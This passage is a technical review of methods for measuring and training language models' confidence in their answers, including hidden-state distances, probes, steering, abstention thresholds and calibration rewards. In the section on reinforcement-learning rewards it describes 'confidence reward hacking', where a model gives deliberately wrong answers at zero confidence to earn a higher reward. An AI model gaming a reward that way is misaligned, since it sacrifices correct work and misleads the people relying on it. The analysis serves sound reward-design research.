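Pinocchio and the other second models judge an answer from outside the model that wrote it. Anyone who runs the main model on their own hardware can also use its hidden states. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. Hidden states vary continuously, even in a model that states only eight different confidence values. The coarseness might therefore arise only when the model turns a hidden state into a token such as "95". Or the hidden states might contain little finer information about whether the answer is correct, in which case the model could not report a more precise confidence.

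These methods need access to the model's internals, so customers who receive only text, or text with token probabilities, can't use them. For those customers, the research is mainly useful as evidence of what a stated confidence number measures.

### Mahalanobis distance on generated text

Classifier researchers already had a confidence score based on hidden states. It measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those of the training examples, on the assumption that a classifier is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They compute the centre $\mu$ of the training examples' hidden states and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the states spread in each direction. A new input with the hidden state $h$ gets the score

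$$U(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, and a higher score means more uncertainty. The score gives more weight to directions in which the training examples vary little. If hidden states consisted of two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 4 and 1, an input 4 units from the centre would score 1 if it differed only in the first number and 16 if it differed only in the second.

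The score takes little compute and often beats an ensemble on text classification. But it did poorly when Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) applied it directly to text from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and measured how far the average lay from the centre. On most of their eleven datasets, rejecting the answers with the largest distances was about as good as rejecting at random. The exception was the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and even there the probability of the string was a better guide.

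Averaging is one reason for the failure. An answer may depend on one name or number, and the average mixes that token's hidden state with those of all the other tokens. Two hidden states far from the centre on opposite sides can even average to a point close to it.

The other reason is that a language model has no usable training set for this purpose. A classifier's developers have its training examples, but a general language model learns from an enormous collection of text that its developer usually doesn't publish. The model may also do badly on parts of that text, so closeness to it wouldn't show that an answer is correct.

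### Measuring the distance from correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the missing training set with the model's own correct answers. They had the model answer labelled questions and kept the answers that matched the reference. For summaries and long replies, they kept the answers that passed a quality cutoff. They then computed a separate centre and covariance matrix for each layer from the hidden states of the tokens in those answers.

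For a new answer, the method computes each token's distance from the centre before averaging, so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel. This gives one number per layer. Neighbouring layers produce similar numbers, so the method compresses the list to ten components. It then fits a linear regression on these components to predict the answer's quality. The regression is fitted on questions that weren't used to set the centres, because tokens that helped set a centre tend to lie closer to it than new ones would.

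The most successful versions also subtract the distance to a second centre, computed from the model's output on unrelated prompts. This stops a token from getting a high score just because it is rare in all kinds of text.

The score in a classifier measures how unfamiliar an input is, but with the new reference set it measures how much an answer differs from answers known to be correct. The method therefore needs right-or-wrong labels, as recalibration does. Restricting the reference set to good answers made a large difference on two of the datasets.

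The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets. The measure is the selective accuracy area, or the same area for a graded quality score, rescaled so that random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.687 | 0.582 | 0.277 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.669 | 0.466 | 0.171 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
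| Token distances with regression | 0.394 | 0.542 | 0.251 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Distances and string probability | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

How much the distances contribute varies widely by dataset. On GSM8K they account for most of the combination's performance, but on TriviaQA they are much worse than string probability and improve its score by only 0.015 when added to it. On MMLU both scores are mediocre alone, but the combination is very good. Over all eleven datasets, the combination had the best average rank of the 14 methods in the main comparison. It was close to useless for ranking summaries of CNN news stories by factual accuracy, with a score of 0.016.

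The method added 5% to 8% to the running time, while the sampling methods added at least 315%. On most datasets, a few hundred labelled examples worked almost as well as several thousand.

Those labels have to come from similar questions. When Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted everything on the other datasets, the combined score's result on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the result for string probability. On MMLU it fell only to 0.681. A hybrid that merged the two scores without putting both into the regression did better, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

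Later comparisons of confidence methods don't necessarily test the repaired version. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) addresses the missing training set by fitting its Mahalanobis scores to each task's own training data, but it still averages the hidden states over the answer beforehand.

### A trained confidence head

A simpler method drops the distances and trains a classifier directly on the hidden state. In November 2026, Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, added such a "confidence head" to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They took the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer, standardized its 2,304 numbers to get $\mathbf{z}$, and fitted

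$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

This is Platt scaling with 2,304 inputs instead of one. The language model stayed unchanged, and fitting the head took less than two minutes once the hidden states were available. The test set had 10,705 answers, about 98% of them to questions from SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer. The language model got about 80% of the answers right.

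| Score | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Token score | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 22.7% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% |

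Stated confidence had a third of the head's ECE, but it took only eight values and had a resolution of only 0.012. Its ECE was low because those values clustered near the model's overall accuracy, and a constant score equal to that accuracy would also have a low ECE. No threshold on stated confidence gave a set of answers that was even 90% accurate.

The Brier score also hides the difference. The head's large reliability error and high resolution nearly cancel, and both terms are close to zero for stated confidence. The two methods therefore score 0.16 and 0.15, about the same as reporting 80% on every answer.

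Recalibrating with Platt scaling cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, while the Brier score of stated confidence stayed at 0.15. The head had been underconfident partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave correct answers less weight in training. Grading was also stricter in training, because each training question had only one reference answer while the test questions had several.

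The gap between stated confidence (0.57) and the head (0.88) overstates how much the hidden state contributes, because the head was trained on about 75,000 graded answers and stated confidence used none. Text-only classifiers trained on the same grades, using only the passage, question and answer, reached 0.80. Labelled training could therefore account for about three quarters of the gap, and customers of closed models can train a text-only classifier too. The hidden state matters more at strict accuracy targets, where the head accepted 62.1% of the answers and the best text-only classifier accepted 22.7%.

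The head's ranking carried over fairly well to six new question sets, with an average AUROC of 0.82. But the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen on the new data, partly because the model got only 65% of these questions right. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might state its confidence more usefully.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

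If a model's hidden states contain a better confidence estimate than the one it states, the stated number must depend on something else. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both signals in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. Then they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, to predict that success rate before the model began its answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state when asked only for a rating.

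On new questions, the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the two signals are independent. If two numbers in a hidden state nearly always rise and fall together, and each probe uses a different one, the probes' directions are at right angles but their predictions almost coincide. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets. That is stronger evidence of separation, but stated confidence can't be entirely unrelated to accuracy, because it usually ranks answers somewhat better than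 chance.

Using a different measure, Miao and Ungar found that how well confidence and accuracy align inside the model depends on what it is asked to do. They subtracted the average hidden state on low-confidence replies from the average on high-confidence ones to get a confidence direction, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply.

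They attribute the reversal to reasoning that contaminates the confidence signal. But written reasoning can't be the cause, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any. Separating the requests doesn't always help either, since it worsened GPT-3.5-Turbo's calibration in Tian and colleagues' tests.

Miao and Ungar then used steering, which changes a model's output by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states, without any retraining. They built the vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence replies to the same question, and scaled it by a strength $\alpha$:

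$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

For Mistral on mathematics problems, average stated confidence was 23% at a steering strength of $\alpha = -0.75$, 65% with no steering and 99% at $\alpha = 0.75$. The correction takes a target confidence for each question from the accuracy probe and applies the steering strength that produces that confidence on average. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

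Each steered confidence was an average over 50 replies, which takes a lot of compute, and averaging alone would make the scores less coarse. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of reporting the probe's recalibrated output directly. That would take one pass and no steering, so steering is worthwhile only if the confidence has to appear in the model's own text.

### Where the model computes its stated confidence

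A model could work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it could already have an estimate in its hidden states when it finishes answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. They focused on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so that state can't depend on a request for confidence that comes later.

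Steering at the line break changed the confidence the model later stated, and worked best in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the estimate forms at the line break and later moves to the colon.

Swapping hidden states gave more specific evidence. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying it from another high-confidence answer had much less effect. They also cut the colon's direct connection to the question and answer, which changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting its connection to the line break changed up to 21%.

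The second result appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, cutting the connection had no effect, possibly because the information reached the colon through the tokens in between. All the effects were partial, so this is probably one of several routes.

The estimate at the line break contains information that the token score doesn't. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better than the length-normalized token score at predicting correctness (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

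Other experiments on factual questions also found little hidden information about correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a probe on Gemma 3's hidden state just before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.62 for the token score. The head on Gemma 2 did much better, perhaps because the SQuAD passage was in the prompt and the hidden state could reflect whether the answer fitted it. Without such a passage, a model that never learned the fact has nothing comparable to check its answer against.

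The model does round its confidence when it reports it, but this rounding is the smaller problem. Weighting the digits by their probabilities broke nearly all of Qwen3-32B's ties but hardly improved its ranking. Most of a trained head's gain comes from information that the stated number doesn't reflect at any level of precision.

### Giving an answer or withholding it

A model's stated confidence may indicate whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token scores predicted the choice and correctness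 about equally well.

Ordinary confidence could produce a gap like this. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token score could account for. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49).

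Hidden states showed the same split. A probe applied immediately after Gemma 4 31B had answered, before it was given the option to abstain, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to the token score also changed how often the model abstained.

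This seems hard to square with RiskEval, a test that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence above which a model should answer is 0.5 for a wrong-answer penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues stated the penalty in the prompt and tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered nearly every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, and telling them to use it to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

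The two results are compatible. Kumaran's experiment shows which answers a model withholds, and RiskEval shows that the cutoff doesn't move when the penalty for mistakes rises. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 90 answers and 60% on ten others, and withholds only those ten whatever the penalty. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet with a penalty of 100 it should withhold every answer.

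There is more real disagreement about whether instructions can move the cutoff at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions only if it was more than $T$% confident, and it did abstain more as $T$ rose. For an answer with a recalibrated token score of $C$%, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

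Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. In twelve versions of small open models, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already too high to rise much, but raising the threshold also reduced it without the line. GPT-4o may have responded better because of its size, the multiple-choice format or the prompt, and these studies differ in all three.

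An operator can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. In RiskEval, this improved the results of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. But every model still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because its stated confidence was far too high (ECEs were between 0.47 and 0.85).

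The score therefore needs recalibration first. Moon recalibrated the probability a model gave to its own answer being correct. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. When the labels for recalibration came from TriviaQA but the questions came from PopQA, the models gave so many wrong answers at the 75% threshold that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

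## Training a model to state finer confidence

Training changes the confidence a model writes, whereas recalibration corrects it afterwards. Customers who receive only text can therefore benefit if the provider does the training. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) first did this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, using the model's measured accuracy on that type of question as the target. Its confidence stayed moderately calibrated on new types of question.

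A classifier needs no such targets, because its training penalty already rewards accurate probabilities. Penalties with this property are called proper scoring rules, and the Brier score is another. If an answer has a true chance $\eta$ of being correct, stating a confidence $c$ has an expected penalty of

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

which is lowest at $c = \eta$. Training can push a classifier's probability up or down by a tiny amount. A stated confidence is text, and there is no tiny step from "80" to "81", so the penalty can't be applied to it directly.

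### A Brier score over confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solved this by averaging the penalty over every confidence the model could have written. The model answers a question, and just before it writes its confidence, they read the probability $q_i$ of each token from 0 to $N$, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to one. For percentages, $N$ is 100. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

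$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "60" a probability of 0.2, and the answer is wrong. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Shifting a little probability from "90" to "60" lowers the penalty slightly, and training relies on small improvements like this.

The expected penalty for an answer with a true chance $\eta$ of being correct is

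$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\right]$$

The bracket is a fixed number for each token, and the weights $q_i$ add up to one, so the average is lowest when all the weight is on the token with the smallest bracket. This is the token whose value is nearest to $\eta$. For a true chance of 0.667, that token is "67".

Splitting the probability between tokens raises the expected penalty even if the average confidence is right. At $\eta = 0.5$, the expected penalty is 0.25 for putting all the probability on "50" and 0.5 for dividing it equally between "0" and "100". A perfectly trained model would therefore put all its probability on one token, so weighting the digits by their probabilities, which broke Qwen3-32B's ties, would only return that token's value.

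Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They needed only one answer per question, and training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Besides HotpotQA, they tested the models on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. The table gives results before and after training.

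| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Platt scaling might have lowered ECE as much on HotpotQA, but with a positive slope it can't change AUROC. The improved ranking on the other four tests is therefore the more important result. Calibration depended more on the subject. The Llama model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.041 after Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.231 after they trained it on GSM8K.

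The ranking gains don't seem to depend on the models using more distinct values, though Li and colleagues don't report how many they used. They trained Qwen and Ministral on a scale from 0 to 9. When they asked the Llama model, which they had trained with percentages, to choose between "high", "medium" and "low", its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model using the same three words. Training had mainly made the model better at deciding which answers belonged at which level.

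Training lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, by up to 5.7 percentage points. A linear layer trained on the Llama model's hidden states gave much of the benefit without retraining the model. Its average AUROC over the five tests was 0.656, compared with 0.592 for the untrained model's stated confidence and 0.674 for the fully trained model's.

Customers can't retrain GPT-4o in this way, so Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Like Pinocchio, it is a surrogate model, but it writes its rating as a number. The ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but most of the gain came from StrategyQA, where it rose from 0.524 to 0.649. The average gain on the other four tests was 0.010. The Llama model mainly corrected GPT-4o's overconfidence, which recalibration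 can also do.

### A continuous score from a special token

Zhang, Liu and Patras (2025), in *GrACE*, avoided written numbers altogether. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to put it at the end of each reply. The confidence is the softmax probability of that token:

$$c = \frac{e^{\,\mathbf{e}_{*}\cdot\mathbf{z}}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,\mathbf{e}_v\cdot\mathbf{z}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the final layer's hidden state at the end of the reply, $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the vector that represents token $v$, and $\mathbf{e}_{*}$ is the vector for the new token. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, as a classifier's can, so ties should almost disappear.

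Zhang and colleagues also used the hidden states to set the targets. They trained a linear probe on these states to predict whether each answer was right, then sorted the answers into bins by the probe's score. As in histogram binning, each bin's accuracy became the target for every answer in it. They then trained the model to minimize the squared difference between $c$ and the target, with a second penalty that kept its replies close to the original ones. The model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

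The table averages the results for three models (Phi-3 3.8B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on TriviaQA and SciQ.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.311 | 0.596 |
| String probability | 0.164 | 0.731 |
| Trained second model, text only | 0.107 | 0.771 |
| Special token | 0.068 | 0.821 |

The special token improved both calibration and ranking, but its advantage over string probability varied. The advantage was only 0.004 for Phi-3 and 0.016 for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, but 0.263 for Llama 2 on SciQ. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one dataset and evaluated on the other, ECE rose by about 0.03 and AUROC fell by about 0.04. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because both datasets consist of short factual questions.

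An operator with the model's weights can read the score, but it doesn't appear in the reply as a written percentage would. A customer who receives only the model's text can't use the score unless the provider converts it to a number and prints it.

### Rewarding a right answer and an accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning handles written numbers more easily because it only has to score finished replies. The model writes several replies to a question, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no reason to state a low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence $c$:

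$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

Stating 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.24 when the answer is right and loses 0.56 when it is wrong, so it pays only if the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. In general, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

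$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the reward for correctness, the model could get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. That answer would get 0, the highest possible reward, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right and an accurate confidence would get −0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on real question sets.

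Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent deliberate mistakes. If the squared error counts double, an answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.125 even at the best confidence, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence gets 0. A deliberate mistake also gets a higher reward under a logarithmic penalty, $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that their kind of reward favours both accuracy and calibration, but their proof requires a bounded scoring rule, and the logarithmic rule is unbounded.

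Their reward is also closely related to thresholds. Suppose an operator gives 1 point for a right answer and, as in RiskEval, sets a penalty for a wrong one, here $t/(1-t)$, which puts the threshold for answering at $t$. Tan and colleagues show that averaging such schemes over many values of $t$ produces a safe reward. With a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each threshold, a model that answers whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence $c$ gets

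$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. It therefore trains the model for an operator whose threshold isn't known in advance, which is also when coarse confidence is most limiting.

Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, on both the kinds of question used in training and other kinds, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, and accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% on every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.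 A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model states in its reasoning.

### Training depends on the values a model already states

Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that Damani and colleagues' reward mostly redistributes answers among the few confidence values a model already uses. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. After training with the reward, Qwen3-8B used about 16 distinct values on a typical mathematics test, and the three most common covered 68% of its answers. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

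The reason is that training can hardly strengthen a value that the model almost never states. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating the value $c_i$, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward over all values, the update to that value's logit is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model would state 95% with probability 0.98, 90% with probability 0.019 and 30% with probability 0.001. With the squared-error term as the reward, the update is 0.0012 for "90%" and 0.0004 for "30%", so training strengthens "90%" almost three times as much as the correct value. In practice, the model has to write "30%" before it can be rewarded for it, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight replies would include that value.

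The same formula describes the updates in ConfTuner, whose penalty is also an average over the values, but ConfTuner computes the effect on every token at each update, whether or not the model chooses that token. Lin and colleagues found evidence of a related limit in 2022. Their results suggested that GPT-3 stated only the exact percentages that had appeared in its training examples.

Wang, Luo and colleagues' remedy is a supervised stage, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen3-8B answer each of 36,915 mathematics problems 50 times and gave each reply the target

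$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}y$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 replies that were right and $y$ shows whether this reply was. If 20 of the 50 were right, right replies get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20, and the average over all 50 is still 0.40. The two parts serve different purposes: $q$ teaches the model how hard the question is, and $y$ separates good replies from bad ones to the same question.

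The model solved many problems either every time or never, so 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore kept 349 replies for each of the 100 possible targets. They used wrong replies to train only the confidence, so the model didn't learn to copy the reasoning in them.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests on other subjects. Reinforcement learning used Damani and colleagues' reward.

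| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Supervised stage | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Wang, Luo and colleagues emphasize that AUROC didn't improve during reinforcement learning. With this reward and two others, it fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68, while ECE also fell. Yet in the table, reinforcement learning alone raised AUROC by 0.105 on mathematics tests. The difference may arise because training kept only problems the model got right in some replies and wrong in others, where ranking is hardest. The test results show that reinforcement learning can improve ranking even when it leaves the confidence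 coarse.

Adding the supervised stage raised the number of distinct confidence values from 16 to 87 on a typical mathematics test and from 19 to 95 on a test in another subject. Ranking improved much less, especially on other subjects, where AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. The supervised stage alone made ranking worse on other subjects and improved only ECE. Calibration on those subjects was still poor after both stages. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, ECE was still 0.363, down from 0.561.

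Another comparison shows even more clearly that using more confidence values doesn't necessarily improve ranking. After supervised training with equal numbers of replies for each target, the model put 14% of its answers at the extremes, compared with 76% without this balancing. The effective number of values, which discounts rarely used ones, was 29.9 with balancing and 3.3 without. But AUROC was slightly higher without balancing, at 0.817 against 0.799. Balancing is useful because it gives reinforcement learning more values to work with, but it doesn't by itself add information about which answers are right.

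Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained the model on four different scales, with both stages each time.

| Scale | Possible values | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 3 | 0.796 | 0.677 | 0.159 |
| 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.141 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.121 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.086 |

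Most of the ranking gain came from moving to a scale of 21 values. Increasing that to 101 values improved AUROC by less than 0.003, although it lowered ECE in mathematics. Steps of 5% are therefore fine enough for ranking these answers, provided the model uses the whole scale.

### Teaching Gemma how often its samples are right

Sampling ranks answers well for some models but takes many replies per question. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state the result of ten samples in a single reply. Before this training, the model gave its highest confidence to 98% of its answers, and its AUROC on trivia questions was 0.554.

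Cacioli registered the design in advance. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer followed by that confidence, using only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

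That filter ruined the experiment because it removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%. AUROC on new trivia questions fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the registered criterion for stopping.

Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, as an unregistered follow-up. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets got 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format. Accuracy was again lower, at 49.7%.

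The successful model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. An operator could recalibrate the two values but would have only one useful threshold, between them. This happened because 85% of the training questions had either no correct replies or ten. Wang, Luo and colleagues had a similar concentration at the extremes and reduced it by balancing the targets, which Cacioli didn't try.

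Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and concludes that the trained model kept about three quarters of their signal. That comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples match the reference answer, which requires already knowing it. Ordinary agreement among the samples doesn't require the reference answer, but it misses mistakes that all ten repeat. On the same questions, the trained model's stated confidence fell between two fairer comparisons, a score based on the first token's probabilities (AUROC 0.701) and a probe on the untrained model's final-layer hidden states (0.805).

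Some of the gain carried over to MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to attribute to training on trivia. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format and Cacioli used a different program to read them.
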